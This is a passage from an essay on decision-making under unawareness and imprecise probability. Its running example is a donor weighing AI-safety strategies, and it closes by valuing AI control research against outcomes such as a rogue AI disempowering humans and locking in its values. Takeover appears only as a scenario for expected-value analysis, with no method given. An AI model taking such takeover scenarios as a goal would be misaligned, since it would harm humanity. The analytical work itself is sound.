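One way to treat every new possibility as a refinement is to include a catch-all from the beginning. Steele and Stefánsson report Chloé de Canson's argument that a rational person would always be open to having missed something, and so would always give the catch-all some credence. On this view, the donor should have started with something like 0.48 and 0.32 for her two original possibilities and 0.2 for the catch-all. When her friend mentions the seizure of power, she might move 0.15 from the catch-all to that possibility, leaving 0.05 for whatever else she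 has missed. She doesn't have to change her other two credences.

Steele and Stefánsson object that "every other way the world might be" may not be a coherent thing to have a credence in, since nobody can survey all the possibilities it refers to. They also want a theory that applies to people who don't suspect that they have missed anything. The donor does suspect this, so de Canson's view works better for her than as a general theory. But the view requires her to settle on the 0.2 before she knows which possibilities it covers. It also doesn't help with the testing example, where the new idea falls under a hypothesis she already had.

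### Expecting to think of something new

For someone who does suspect a gap, Steele and Stefánsson offer a more modest catch-all. It covers only possibilities she thinks she may have missed and may be able to specify later. Their main example is solar radiation management, which would cool the planet by, for instance, putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. Large volcanic eruptions do this naturally, but nobody has tried it on the scale needed to counter climate change. A policymaker may reasonably expect side effects that no one can yet describe.

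Suppose that using the technique is better than not using it by 10 in every case she has listed. She also gives a credence of 0.1 to some unlisted outcome, and guesses that using the technique would then be worse by 100. The expected value of using it is lower by 1, since 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so she should decline. Someone who maximises expected value in the ordinary way can therefore rationally reject a policy that looks better in every case she has thought of.

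Steele and Stefánsson also use this reasoning in reverse. If a policymaker's preferences are coherent, and she favours the technique in every listed case but declines it overall, we can infer that she expects it to do badly in the unlisted ones. This helps an observer learn what she believes, but it is less helpful to a policymaker who hasn't decided, because she needs the value of the catch-all to form the preference. The inference also needs some cases that she can describe in full. The donor has hardly any, since "AI takes over" and "no takeover" both leave out most of what she cares about.

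They suggest using experience to estimate the value of the catch-all. A policymaker might expect the worst of it because the unforeseen results of major technological changes have tended to disrupt natural and social systems. They compare this to choosing between a film festival and a night at home, which people manage even though part of the festival's appeal is discovering artists they have never heard of. But most people who go to festivals have been to one before, or know someone who has. The comparison is already weaker for solar radiation management, and nobody has experience of what follows a takeover.

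In Karni and Vierø's 2017 model, all unknown consequences have the same value, whichever action leads to them. Vierø drops this assumption in *Lost in objective translation* (2022). She points out that someone might expect pleasant surprises from AI in radiology and unpleasant ones from AI in warfare. Similarly, a person might hope for an unknown benefit from one vaccine and fear an unknown harm from another, even though their scientific descriptions are identical. An observer who treats both vaccines as one option would see that person prefer "vaccine" to "no vaccine" and also "no vaccine" to "vaccine", and would wrongly conclude that the person was irrational.

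In Vierø's model, a state of the world specifies what each available action would lead to, which is either a known consequence or "none of the above". With two actions and two known consequences, there are 3 × 3 = 9 states, and in five of them at least one action leads to something unknown. She proves that preferences meeting certain conditions fit an expected value calculation in which the value of the unknown can vary with the action and the state.

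The donor could use such a model to represent the view that a pause would have better unknown consequences than technical research. But the model takes her actions, the known consequences and her preferences as given. It lets her value the unknown consequences of each course differently without providing a reason to. If she has no reason of her own, this freedom may just make it easier to justify the course she already liked.

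### Deferring to a better-informed self

A person who can't predict what she will think of may still be able to predict how it will affect her. Steele and Stefánsson propose a principle for such cases, called awareness reflection. If the only change between now and some later time is that she becomes aware of more, her current credence in any hypothesis should equal her expected later credence, which is the average of her possible later credences, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is.

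Suppose the donor's credence in a takeover is 0.4. She thinks that if she spent a year listening to people from very different fields, it would end up at either 0.6 or 0.3, with equal probability. She should move to the average, 0.45, now, because her future self will be just as rational and will have thought of more possibilities.

They support the principle with a Dutch book argument, which shows that someone who violates it will accept a series of bets that is certain to lose her money. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 50% chance that, once she is more aware, her credence in an AI pause by 2030 will be 0.3. But she doesn't defer to that future self, because even on the supposition that this will happen, her credence in the pause now is 0.5. A bookmaker can sell her three bets that she considers fair:

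- for £25, a bet that pays £100 if her credence becomes 0.3 and the pause happens;
- for £25, a bet that pays £50 if her credence doesn't become 0.3;
- for £10, a bet that pays £20 if her credence does become 0.3.

She has paid £60. If her credence doesn't become 0.3, she gets back £50. If it does, she collects £20, and the bookmaker offers her £30 for a promise to pay him £100 if the pause happens. She now considers that a fair price, so she accepts. Her £100 bet covers the promise exactly, so she again has £50 and has lost £10 in either case.

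Awareness reflection is weaker than reverse Bayesianism. A person may be equally confident of sun and cloud, and be sure that learning about another kind of weather will make her three times as confident of one as of the other, without knowing which. She satisfies awareness reflection even though she is certain that the ratio of her confidence in sun to her confidence in cloud will change.

It applies only if she has credences about her own future credences and trusts the process that will change them. Steele and Stefánsson exclude cases where something else, such as a mind-altering drug, interferes with her thinking. This exclusion matters for the donor, whose views might change after a year among AI researchers because she had learned about new possibilities, or because she wanted her new friends to respect her. She should defer to the change only if it comes from the new possibilities,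 and she may find it hard to tell whether it does.

They suggest extending the principle to preferences. If the donor predicts that greater awareness would make her prefer the pause campaign to technical research, she already has a reason to prefer it. The pessimistic induction from past reversals doesn't usually support such a specific prediction. She may be fairly sure that something will change her ranking of the four courses, but unless she can say how, she has no better ranking to adopt now.

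### Discovering new options

New options raise somewhat different questions from new outcomes. Suppose the donor discovers a fifth option, paying for independent inspectors inside AI companies. She needs to know what would happen if she chose it, and whether its existence changes anything she believed about the other four. Unlike the seizure of power, this option doesn't require a credence that it is true.

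Steele and Stefánsson set aside whether options need special treatment, although they think their model is probably general enough to include them. In Vierø's construction, each state specifies the consequence of every action, so adding an action splits each old state into one for each consequence that action could have. With two known consequences and "none of the above", each old state becomes three, so adding a third action turns nine states into 27.

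Formally, a new option refines the old states, and a reverse Bayesian would leave the donor's credences about the first four courses unchanged. Often that is sensible, since being able to pay for inspectors doesn't make technical research any more or less effective. But as in the testing example, the discovery can also be evidence. If she can pay for inspectors, so can governments and richer donors, and perhaps a takeover is less likely than she thought. Even if her old credences stay fixed, they don't determine how she should divide each old state into three, so she must judge from scratch how well the inspectors would work.

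Discovering new options along the way also limits how far ahead a decision-maker can plan. In standard game theory, a strategy specifies in advance what a player will do in every situation she might face. In *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, Foo and Schipper (2026) study games in which players may discover new actions as they play. They conclude that a strategy in such games "cannot be conceived as an ex ante plan of action". A theorist who sees the whole game can list what a player would do in each situation, but the player can't adopt that list as a plan at the start, because it includes actions she doesn't yet know about.

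Suppose the donor funds a research group for two years, and its work then reveals a way to monitor how companies use their AI chips. At the start, she could plan to renew the grant if the work went well and otherwise end it, but she couldn't plan to switch the money to chip monitoring. At most, she could promise to reconsider after two years, which would leave the actual choice until then.

A player can pick a complete plan at random before the game or randomise separately at each decision. Kuhn's theorem (1953) shows that if players remember everything they knew and did, any way of picking plans at random has an equivalent that works decision by decision. Foo and Schipper prove that this still holds when awareness can grow, provided players don't invent false past events to explain how they got where they are. So a player who can't survey all the plans in advance can decide as she goes along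 and still produce any pattern of play that random plans could have produced, though this doesn't show that her decisions will be good.

The theorem concerns a game in which the theorist already knows every possible move. At each point, the players also expect that their view of the game will not expand. The donor, however, suspects that new options will appear, which may affect how much flexibility she wants to keep.

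### The size and value of the catch-all

These theories can help the donor avoid some mistakes. She can check whether a new idea weakens her old evidence before she rescales her credences, and correct for any change she already expects. But to compare her four courses, she still needs a credence in the catch-all and its value under each course.

Statisticians have rules for estimating something close to the credence, which they developed for problems such as whether the next animal caught will belong to an unknown species. Schipper (2022), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, shows what a person's choices between bets must be like if her beliefs follow such a rule. In one version, if *T* observations have produced something new *n* times, the chance that the next one will be new is

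(*αn* + *θ*) / (*T* + *θ*).

A higher *θ* means she expected more novelty to begin with, and a higher *α* means past novelties raise her expectation of another by more. Suppose the donor's discussion group has reviewed its AI strategy 20 times and found a new consideration in 8 of those reviews. With *α* = 0.5 and *θ* = 1, the chance of finding another in the next review is 5/21, or about 24%. With *α* = 0 and the same *θ*, it is 1/21, or about 5%. These latter values give a rule that Augustus De Morgan proposed in 1838.

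Schipper shows how to work out *α* and *θ* from a person's bets, but the bets reveal only what that person believes, which may be wrong. The rule also assumes that each observation comes about in a similar way, which is plausible for animals caught in the same forest but much less so for reviews of a technology that keeps changing. The chance that the next review will produce a new possibility also differs from the chance that something missing from the person's list will happen. A group may stop having new ideas because it has covered everything important or because it has run out of imagination.

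The value of the catch-all is harder still. In the donor's first calculation, technical research had an expected value of 91 and doing nothing had 90. Suppose she now gives the catch-all a credence of *c* whichever she chooses, and keeps 91 and 90 as the values if it turns out to be false. Write *r* for the value of the catch-all if she funds the research and *n* for its value if she does nothing. The advantage of the research is then

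(1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × (*r* − *n*).

If *r* and *n* are equal, the research is the better option for any *c* below 1, so a high probability on the catch-all doesn't by itself change the ranking. But with *c* at 0.2, doing nothing is better if *n* exceeds *r* by more than 4, on a scale where a takeover and its absence are 100 apart. With *c* at 0.05, *n* would have to exceed *r* by more than 19. If the research also changes the probability of the catch-all, *c* differs between the two options and the calculation needs another term.

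A donor who thinks that the unknown effects cancel out is in effect setting *r* equal to *n*. She needs a reason for that, as she would for any other pair of values, and none of the models provides one. She could still use her best guess at *r* − *n*, or she could allow a range of values, some favouring the research and others favouring doing nothing.

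## Deciding between a single expected value and a range

Suppose the donor gives the catch-all a credence of 0.2 but can't say how the unknown results of funding the research compare with those of doing nothing. On her scale, where a takeover and its absence are 100 points apart, she finds any difference from −10 to +10 defensible. (These and later numbers about her are invented.) Funding the research is then 1.2 points worse than doing nothing at the lower end (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−10) = −1.2) and 2.8 points better at the upper end.

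She could settle on a best guess for the difference, say 0. Then the research is better by 0.8, and she should fund it. Or she could keep the whole range from −1.2 to 2.8, in which case she can't tell which option is better.

### The case for one number

One argument for settling on a number comes from coherence theorems, which prove that judgements or preferences meeting certain conditions fit an exact probability distribution. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, describes a theorem about judgements of likelihood. Apart from a technical condition, it requires that:

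- if A is more likely than B, and B than C, then A is more likely than C;
- for any A and B, A is either more likely than B, less likely, or exactly as likely (completeness);
- nothing is less likely than an impossible event or more likely than a certain one;
- adding the same possibility to B and to C, when it is incompatible with both, doesn't change which is more likely.

The disputed condition is completeness, which requires a person to be able to compare every pair of possibilities. If we replace it with a weaker coherence requirement, her judgements fit a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. So the theorem can't persuade someone who doubts completeness.

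In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses a series of bets to argue that perfectly rational agents always have exact probabilities. In a constructed example, the donor's credence in an AI pause by 2030 runs from 0.3 to 0.7. A bookmaker offers her a bet that wins £30 if the pause happens and loses £20 if it doesn't, then a second bet with the outcomes reversed. Together they guarantee her £10. With an exact credence she would accept at least one of them, since the first is favourable above 0.4 and the second below 0.6. With her range, each bet is favourable at one end and unfavourable at the other, so she may decline both and miss the guaranteed £10.

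DiGiovanni replies that people with imprecise beliefs can avoid such losses without acting against their preferences. The donor can accept both bets, because her range permits it. Whether this reply is good enough is part of a wider dispute about money pumps, which are series of trades that exploit a person's preferences.

Even a donor who accepts completeness can't use it to work out what a takeover is worth, because two coherent people may disagree about whether a takeover is better than a future without one.

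In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) consider unawareness no deeper a problem than ordinary uncertainty, but their analogy doesn't supply the missing value either. Greaves has also remarked that people feel uncomfortable because they seem to be making up arbitrary numbers that affect what they do. The objection to exact numbers has to be that the donor has no better reason for the number she picks than for many others, since discomfort alone would be a poor reason to give them up.

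Lewis (2023) argues in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* that people like us should use exact estimates because we make better decisions with them. In December 2017 he gave a 10% chance that another EU country would schedule a referendum on leaving the EU or the eurozone before 2019. With that estimate, he could see that an even-odds bet against it was worth taking. Someone whose range extended above 50% could not say that taking the bet was better than refusing it. No country scheduled a referendum. The researcher Carl Shulman likewise rejects any argument that gives imprecise credences a special status, because "coarsening credences leads to worse decisions and predictions".

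DiGiovanni thinks this begs the question. If "better decisions" means a higher average payoff across a set of test problems, someone has to weight each kind of problem, and exact weights are part of the dispute. This reply seems unconvincing for political forecasting, where almost any reasonable weighting would favour Lewis's bet. It is more convincing for the far future, because nobody has test problems that resemble it. Shulman's point is also partly about rounding. Changing 37% to 40% replaces one exact number with another, so evidence that rounding makes forecasts worse doesn't show that using ranges does.

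Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks a sufficiently enlightened agent would have exact probabilities and maximise expected value. On this view, human limitations make a best guess a poor approximation to the right answer, but they don't change what the right answer is. Whether people should try to maximise expected value explicitly is a messy practical question, but Greenblatt thinks acting on one's best estimate usually works well, with extra caution about actions that could do great harm.

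DiGiovanni answers that a standard for us has to fit our evidence and abilities, and he doubts that even an ideal reasoner would always have exact credences. Greenblatt's view depends on there being a single answer to approximate. If ideal reasoners with the donor's evidence could rationally arrive at either −1.2 or 2.8, there is no single answer for 0.8 to approximate. Even if they would all arrive at the same number, the donor still needs some reason to think it is closer to 0.8 than to −0.8.

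### What a range means

Someone with imprecise credences has a set of probability distributions instead of one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* explains that she updates on new evidence by conditionalising each distribution. It also says that the lowest and highest probabilities don't fully describe her beliefs. For example, the donor's credence that a pause would reduce the risk of a takeover might run from 0.4 to 0.6, and so might her credence that it wouldn't. The two intervals don't show that any distribution giving one claim 0.4 gives the other 0.6.

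A donor who gives a range from −1.2 to 2.8 is being as precise as her reasons allow and declines to be more precise. The range doesn't express uncertainty about a hidden true expected value, or predict where she would end up after more thought. By contrast, a forecaster who says 40%, and expects further research to move her to somewhere between 35% and 45%, has an exact credence that she holds tentatively. Lewis recommends describing deep uncertainty in this second way, as a fragile best guess.

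DiGiovanni illustrates the motive for using a range with someone trying to judge whether a pause would reduce existential risk. A pause might give researchers and institutions time to prepare. But it might come when AI systems are still too different from the dangerous ones for safety work on them to be useful, or it might let computing power build up and make progress more sudden afterwards. After much thought, she can't say that either case is stronger, but they don't seem equally strong either. If forced to guess, she would say that a pause reduces the risk, but this feels so arbitrary that she wonders whether she has to guess at all.

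Clifton's *You probably already like imprecise probabilities* gives the example of a friend who, when asked for the chance of rain tomorrow, answers "0.50496847". The friend could defend this answer with the usual arguments for precision: people who guess more decimals do better on average, or leaving out decimals throws away information. Clifton expects most readers to find the answer silly anyway. Readers who do already accept some imprecision, and the remaining disagreement is about how much.

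One reader replied that 0.5 is an exact number too, and about as accurate. In the reader's view, the extra digits are silly because they suggest a very stable estimate, and hardly any real decision depends on them. This is a good answer about rain but a weaker one for the donor, whose gift might change the chance of a takeover by one in a million. She needs to know the direction of a change in the sixth decimal place.

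### Whether to average over the range

Lewis objects that decision rules for ranges let any single distribution in the set block a comparison. Under the maximality rule, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under every distribution, so an option that does better under a thousand distributions and worse under one doesn't count as better. He thinks this would be reasonable if people had no idea which distributions were more plausible, but they nearly always have some idea. For example, he might think the chance of rain tomorrow could be 0.05 or 0.7, and still have the impression that one is more reasonable. If the donor has similar impressions, they could give each distribution a second-order weight and take the average.

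DiGiovanni replies that each distribution already represents one way of weighing all the considerations. A decision-maker keeps several distributions because she can't say how to weigh the considerations, and she will usually have the same trouble assigning second-order weights to the distributions. Her intuition about those weights is some evidence, but she can update on it without ending up with a single expected value.

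Lewis is right that a rough impression can be enough. For simplicity, suppose the donor is considering only two views, one on which the research is better by 2.8 and one on which it is worse by 1.2. The weighted average favours the research if she gives the first view a weight above 0.3. If she finds only weights from 0.5 to 0.7 reasonable, the average runs from 0.8 to 1.6, and she should fund the research. DiGiovanni could agree, because a donor who can rule out the other weights should have started with a narrower range. But if she finds all weights from 0.2 to 0.6 reasonable, the average runs from −0.4 to 1.2, and she still can't tell whether the research is better.

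DiGiovanni points out that if the donor gives every distribution equal weight, the result depends on how she sets up the problem. Suppose the pause campaign does good only if it brings about a pause and the pause then reduces the risk. She puts the probability that the campaign brings about a pause anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, and uses the same range for the probability that the resulting pause reduces the risk. The probability of both is then between 0.01 and 0.81, with a midpoint of 0.41. If she instead multiplies the midpoints of the two original ranges, she gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If the campaign is worth funding only when this probability is above 0.3, she would fund it under the first method but not the second. Equal weights make sense for a fair coin because its two sides are symmetrical, but the donor has no comparable symmetry to rely on.

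### Whether intuition only has to beat chance

Another defence of the best guess requires it to be only slightly accurate. Lewis observes that consequentialist decisions need only a balance of probabilities, so even a weak judgement should decide the matter when there is nothing else to go on. If someone held a gun to his head and told him to give to one of two charities, he wouldn't flip a coin. He also quotes the economist Phil Trammell's prediction that a person's guesses will be no better than random until they have thought for some time, which might be thousandths of a second or thousands of years. Lewis takes the success of quick political forecasts as a sign that this time is usually short, even for hard questions about the far future.

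If the donor's intuition picks the better of two options 51% of the time, and a right choice gains as much as a wrong one loses, following it has an expected gain of 0.51 − 0.49 = 2% of what a right choice gains. But an intuition that is right slightly more often than not can still lose on average if a wrong choice loses more than a right one gains. If it loses 10% more, the expected result is 0.51 − 0.49 × 1.1, a loss of about 3%.

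She also has to know that the figure is above 50%. DiGiovanni cites studies in which people did badly, including Philip Tetlock's finding that "dart-throwing chimps" forecast better than undergraduates, and others in which people were overconfident about the stock market. He doesn't claim that intuition is worse than chance overall, and Lewis cites a different study in which undergraduates beat chance. Untrained intuition seems to do well on some questions and badly on others, and we have no results from the far future to show how well it does there. If any accuracy from 48% to 53% seems reasonable, the expected gain with equal stakes runs from −4% to 6%.

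DiGiovanni grants that a person may have one number she would choose if forced at gunpoint. But nobody is forcing the donor to choose a number, so the donor can leave the comparison of total consequences unsettled and decide on some other ground.

### Whether the endpoints are just as arbitrary

DiGiovanni concedes that the exact values of a range's two endpoints are arbitrary, so a range may look twice as arbitrary as a single number. If the donor's credence that a pause reduces risk runs from roughly 0.4 to 0.7, she can't say whether 0.39 belongs in the range, just as nobody can say exactly how many grains of sand make a heap. But he distinguishes drawing a sharp line around a vague state of belief, which a formal model can't avoid, from picking one point inside the range that her reasons don't favour over the others.

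Lewis raises the related problem that people can't see clearly which distributions are in their set, even though a verdict may depend on one of them. In the donor's calculation, doing nothing becomes better when its unknown results exceed those of the research by more than 4. If her range for the research's unknown results minus those of doing nothing runs from −3.9 to 10, the research wins. If it runs from −4.1 to 10, she has no verdict. If she used the midpoint instead, the research's advantage would fall only from 1.41 to 1.39. Lewis admits that single estimates can be sensitive to such choices too, but he is right that they are usually less so. In borderline cases like this one, the donor should probably admit that it is vague whether the options are comparable. With her original range of −10 to 10, she has no verdict even if an endpoint moves slightly.

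She could play it safe by making the range as wide as possible, but then she might be unable to learn from evidence. Rinard argues in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision* that a credence spread over the whole interval from 0 to 1 prevents inductive learning in certain cases. Suppose a coin lands heads either two thirds of the time or one third of the time. If ten more heads than tails come up, the odds on the first hypothesis rise by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A starting range from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes roughly 0.991 to 0.9999. But if the starting range includes every credence above 0, some credences start so low that they stay close to 0 however many heads come up.

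Moderate ranges avoid that problem when evidence is plentiful, but Lewis worries that evidence about the far future is scarce. If a study only doubles the odds that population growth increases existential risk, a probability range from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes about 0.18 to 0.95, which still includes 0.5. He thinks a few distributions like these, which change little in response to evidence, could make nearly every long-term comparison impossible, and that excluding them for that reason would be ad hoc. DiGiovanni would accept the lack of a verdict if those distributions are reasonable, so the disagreement is about which distributions are reasonable.

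Rinard conjectures that no formal representation of belief can be both fully accurate and maximally specific. If that's right, a single number and the endpoints of a range will both always be partly artificial. The donor then has to ask which of the two misrepresents her beliefs less in the decision she faces.

### Dickens on reasons nobody can state

Michael Dickens defended using best guesses in an entry to the 2026 essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument. He thinks altruists should act as if they had exact probabilities, even if they never write them down. He doesn't discuss imprecise probabilities in detail because he prefers exact ones. He argues in part that unawareness affects every decision, including what to eat, and that far-future forecasts are just harder versions of political forecasts.

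His most distinctive argument is that people can have good reasons they can't state. Mathematicians can often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. Ordinary people know they should keep a promise to pay a driver who rescues them from a desert, though several formal decision theories have trouble explaining why. Perhaps the donor's sense that technical research is a good idea also rests on sound reasoning that she can't articulate.

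DiGiovanni agrees that a judgement can be justified without a formal argument. He calls a comparison arbitrary when the person has, on balance, no more justification for one verdict than for another. An intuition could provide that justification if there were reason to trust it. Mathematicians have reason to trust their intuitions because proofs and counterexamples have corrected those intuitions since they were students. Nobody has had comparable training in judging the long-run effects of AI strategies.

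Dickens also hopes for a formal solution, and sketches one using Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells on a grid develop by simple rules. An observer sees a small square of a much larger grid whose other cells are random. One kind of moving pattern counts as good when it points horizontally and bad when it points vertically. Dickens conjectures that the observer could predict better than chance whether good or bad patterns will dominate the whole grid. That seems plausible, but the observer knows the rules and how the hidden cells are distributed, while the donor doesn't know the equivalent facts about the future.

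He treats unknown considerations as balancing in expectation, and illustrates this with two hidden piles of objects. He has only weak reasons to think either pile is heavier, so he expects the piles to balance. Then their owner takes a pebble from the left pile and shows it to him. He tentatively infers that the left pile is heavier even without the pebble, because a randomly chosen object is more likely to come from the bigger pile.

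A commenter objected that the pebble is strong evidence compared with what Dickens knew before, so it could decide which way to bet even if the earlier reasons hadn't cancelled out. A fairer test would be a trivial fact, such as a light wind blowing dust from one pile to the other. That could decide the bet only if the earlier reasons balanced almost perfectly. The commenter seems right that the pebble doesn't show that they do. Someone who knows nothing else about the piles may still treat them symmetrically, but the donor has specific and conflicting reasons about AI.

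### West on unfinished thinking

West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, treats much of unawareness as unfinished thinking. In one of his examples, supporters of the campaign against eating beef may know every fact they need to see the possible harm, but not have combined those facts.

West lets *v* be her current estimate of how much better one option is than another. He assumes that she can't predict the direction of her own future revisions, since if she could she should revise now. *R* is the total she expects from squaring each future revision and adding them up. A standard result in probability, Cantelli's inequality, then limits the chance that further thought will reverse her ranking:

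P(reversal) ≤ 1 / (1 + *v*²/*R*).

Suppose the research leads by 1 point, the donor's last revision was also 1 point, and each future revision will be half the size of the one before. Then *R* is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3, and the chance of a reversal is at most 25%. If the lead is still 1 after two more revisions, the chance is at most about 2%. But if she expects twenty more revisions of a full point each, *R* is 20 and the limit is 95%, which is too high to reassure her.

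So much depends on whether revisions get smaller. West argues that they usually do, because people think first about whatever seems most important to them. His example is a person choosing between research projects who considers how useful the results would be long before she considers which project her friend Bob finds cooler. Bob might become a powerful politician whose opinion matters most, but by her own judgment she was right to consider his opinion later. West adds that the chess program Stockfish uses a similar method, searching for longer when the move it ranks best keeps changing.

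Another participant, Pedro Afonso, objected that chess programs rely on evaluations trained on a huge number of games and can fail badly in unfamiliar positions. West answered that the inequality holds for any distribution, but he agreed that some scepticism about estimates of *R* is reasonable.

The arbitrariness objection applies even earlier, because the calculation begins with an exact *v*. The donor finds any starting estimate from −1.2 to 2.8 defensible. Two people with the same facts could start at opposite ends, think until their revisions became tiny, and each become confident that the other was wrong. West claims only that what remains after enough thinking is ordinary uncertainty, for which exact probabilities are a more natural fit, not that a stable best guess will be a good one. But the donor could work out everything that follows from what she knows and still have only a rough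 idea of what "AI takes over" covers. West also says that the most compelling reversals he has seen came from facts that people didn't know at the time, which his limit doesn't cover.

His method is still useful for deciding when to stop thinking. The donor can use it to judge whether more reflection on what she already knows is likely to change a conclusion, though it can't supply the values that the conclusion depends on.

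### What each choice commits the donor to

A donor who uses a single expected value has to include every consideration that might matter, however speculative. If she leaves out the values of AI systems after a takeover because they are hard to estimate, her total depends on an omission she hasn't justified. Lewis accepts much of this. He thinks effective altruists have probably spent too much time refining easy estimates, such as how many deaths mosquito nets prevent, and too little on harder questions with larger effects, such as whether economic growth is good in the long run.

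She also has to let small considerations break ties. DiGiovanni gives the example of an open letter calling for a pause, which had nearly 34,000 signatures and might later have 40,000. If she gave exactly equal credence to a pause reducing and increasing the risk, and treats signatures as weak evidence that it helps, the extra 6,000 should make her lean towards it. Someone with a range updates every distribution in her set but may still have no verdict. Dickens says he would learn something if the number grew faster than he expected, although his opinion would probably keep shifting because each further bit of thinking changes it more than 6,000 signatures do.

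In the donor's own calculation, a new consideration worth 0.5 in favour of the research would raise her range to between −0.7 and 3.3, which is still inconclusive. A consideration in its favour would have to be worth more than 1.2 to settle the matter. If the verdict depends on several deep uncertainties and further research can resolve only one of them, she may know more and still be unable to compare her options.

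Keeping a range doesn't commit her to doing nothing, since doing nothing is one of the options she can't rank. Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, argues that every choice is a kind of bet, so people have to turn their uncertainty into a decision. DiGiovanni agrees that she has to choose but doesn't think her choice reveals a hidden estimate of total consequences. She might choose because she has a duty to help end a present atrocity such as factory farming, or to avoid a course that would require her to deceive people. She could also spend some of the money on working out how to make such decisions.

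The two approaches often recommend the same thing. If the donor could narrow the difference between the unknown results to a range of −3 to 3, the advantage of the research would be between 0.2 and 1.4, and she should fund it whether she uses that whole range or picks one number from it. Her choice between a number and a range affects what she does only if the range includes both positive and negative values.

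## Working out a range of values for one strategy

The donor's range for the unknown effects of her research grant, −10 to +10, was invented. To defend a range of her own, she has to derive it from what she believes about particular outcomes. DiGiovanni proposes a method for this called unawareness-inclusive expected value, or UEV. Rough hypotheses can be made precise in different ways, and a strategy's UEV is the set of its expected values under all the ways the agent finds plausible.

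### The four steps

The agent first lists the hypotheses in its awareness set and adds the catch-all. In DiGiovanni's short example, the three hypotheses besides the catch-all are takeover by a misaligned superintelligence, by one aligned with fairly benevolent humans, and by one aligned with fairly malevolent humans. The hypotheses must not overlap, or the agent would count some futures twice.

Next, the agent splits each hypothesis into more specific scenarios. After a misaligned takeover, for example, the AI might turn everything it can reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the reachable universe. Each scenario still represents many possible worlds, which the agent conceives of only vaguely because nobody can describe a whole world.

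In the third step, she gives each scenario an exact value but keeps several probability distributions over the scenarios. For example, given a takeover, one distribution might assign a probability of 0.8 to the paperclip scenario and 0.2 to the 1% scenario, while another reverses these probabilities. She keeps both if she has no good reason to prefer either.

Finally, she computes the strategy's expected value under each distribution. If *p*(*w* | *s*) is the probability of scenario *w* given strategy *s*, and *V*(*w*) is the value of that scenario, then

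EV_p(*s*) = the sum over all *w* of *p*(*w* | *s*) × *V*(*w*).

The UEV of *s* is the set of these results, one for each distribution *p* that she has kept.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the donor values the paperclip scenario at 0, the 1% scenario at 40, and everything else, including the catch-all, at 100. A takeover is then worth 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 40 = 8 under the first distribution and 32 under the second. As before, her credence in a takeover is 9% if she funds the research and 10% if she does nothing. Funding the research therefore has an expected value of 91.72 under the first distribution and 93.88 under the second, compared with 90.8 and 93.2 for doing nothing.

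The two ranges overlap, but the research is ahead by 0.92 under the first distribution and by 0.68 under the second. So it is safer to compare two strategies under one distribution at a time than to compare the ends of their ranges. The donor can have a range of values even if she gives an exact probability of takeover. Her range here comes entirely from not knowing what kind of takeover it would be, and DiGiovanni notes that this source of imprecision is enough for his argument.

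The exact values in the third step are arbitrary, as the endpoints of a range are, but the donor can reduce this problem by splitting again. If she can't decide whether the 1% scenario is worth 20 or 40, she can replace it with two scenarios that have those values and leave their relative weights unspecified.

### The AI control case

DiGiovanni applies the method to his example of AI control (keeping AI systems with harmful aims from doing damage), and asks whether working on it is better than not working on it. He supposes that the future may soon settle into one of a few lasting states:

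- Rogue AI (R): a civilisation from Earth locks in the values of AI systems that have disempowered humans, then starts to colonise space.
- Benevolent human (B): it locks in the values of fairly benevolent humans, then starts to colonise space.
- Malevolent human (M): it does the same with the values of fairly malevolent humans.
- Other (O): anything else happens. This is the catch-all, though it also includes some futures that people have thought of, such as one in which civilisation is destroyed and intelligent life evolves again.

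To keep the model simple, he assumes that the research changes how likely each outcome is but not how good it would be. Write Δp(R) for the change in the probability of R that the research causes, V(R) for the value of R, and so on. The research then changes the expected value of the future by

Δp(R) × V(R) + Δp(B) × V(B) + Δp(M) × V(M) + Δp(O) × V(O).

The four probabilities always add up to 1, so the four changes add up to 0. Once DiGiovanni has chosen three of them, the fourth follows:

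Δp(M) = −Δp(R) − Δp(B) − Δp(O).

He gives a range for each of the other quantities. The values are in units that put R between 0 and 1 by definition, so they can't be compared with the donor's figures out of 100.

| Quantity | Range | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Δp(R) | −0.02 to 0.01 | Control may prevent takeovers, but it may also speed up AI development, make companies complacent or draw people away from better work |
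| Δp(B) | −0.005 to 0.01 | If the research prevents or causes a takeover, benevolent human control is a plausible alternative |
| Δp(O) | −0.021 to 0.026 | The research may affect other catastrophes, such as a war with new weapons that follows from a race between AI developers |
| V(R) | 0 to 1 | By definition |
| V(B) | 0.2 to 2 | Humans may reflect on their values and cooperate better or worse than AI systems would |
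| V(M) | −0.5 to 0.1 | Some human motives are frightening, even compared with those of future AI systems |
| V(O) | −0.2 to 1.5 | If nobody from Earth colonises space, alien civilisations might, with better or worse results |

DiGiovanni calls these ranges "wild guesses" and says he made up the exact numbers. He claims that nobody has good reason to replace the ranges with much more precise ones.

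### Outcome robustness and implementation robustness

People who want to improve the long-run future often pick a terrible outcome, study its causes and then do whatever seems likely to prevent it. DiGiovanni thinks this approach can fail in two ways, a distinction he credits to Anni Leskelä. A strategy has outcome robustness if moving the variable it targets in the intended direction would be good overall. It has implementation robustness if it moves that variable in the intended direction without side effects that outweigh the benefit.

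If control research only moved probability from R to B, its value would depend only on whether it made R less likely and whether B was better than R. The model is more complicated because the probabilities of M and O can also change. DiGiovanni illustrates this with three pairs of results, each using figures from his ranges. The Δp(M) column follows from the other changes.

| Pair | Δp(R) | Δp(B) | Δp(O) | Δp(M) | V(R) | V(B) | V(M) | V(O) | Result |
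|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.020 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 | +0.0058 |
| 1 | −0.020 | 0.0100 | 0.0090 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | −0.0122 |
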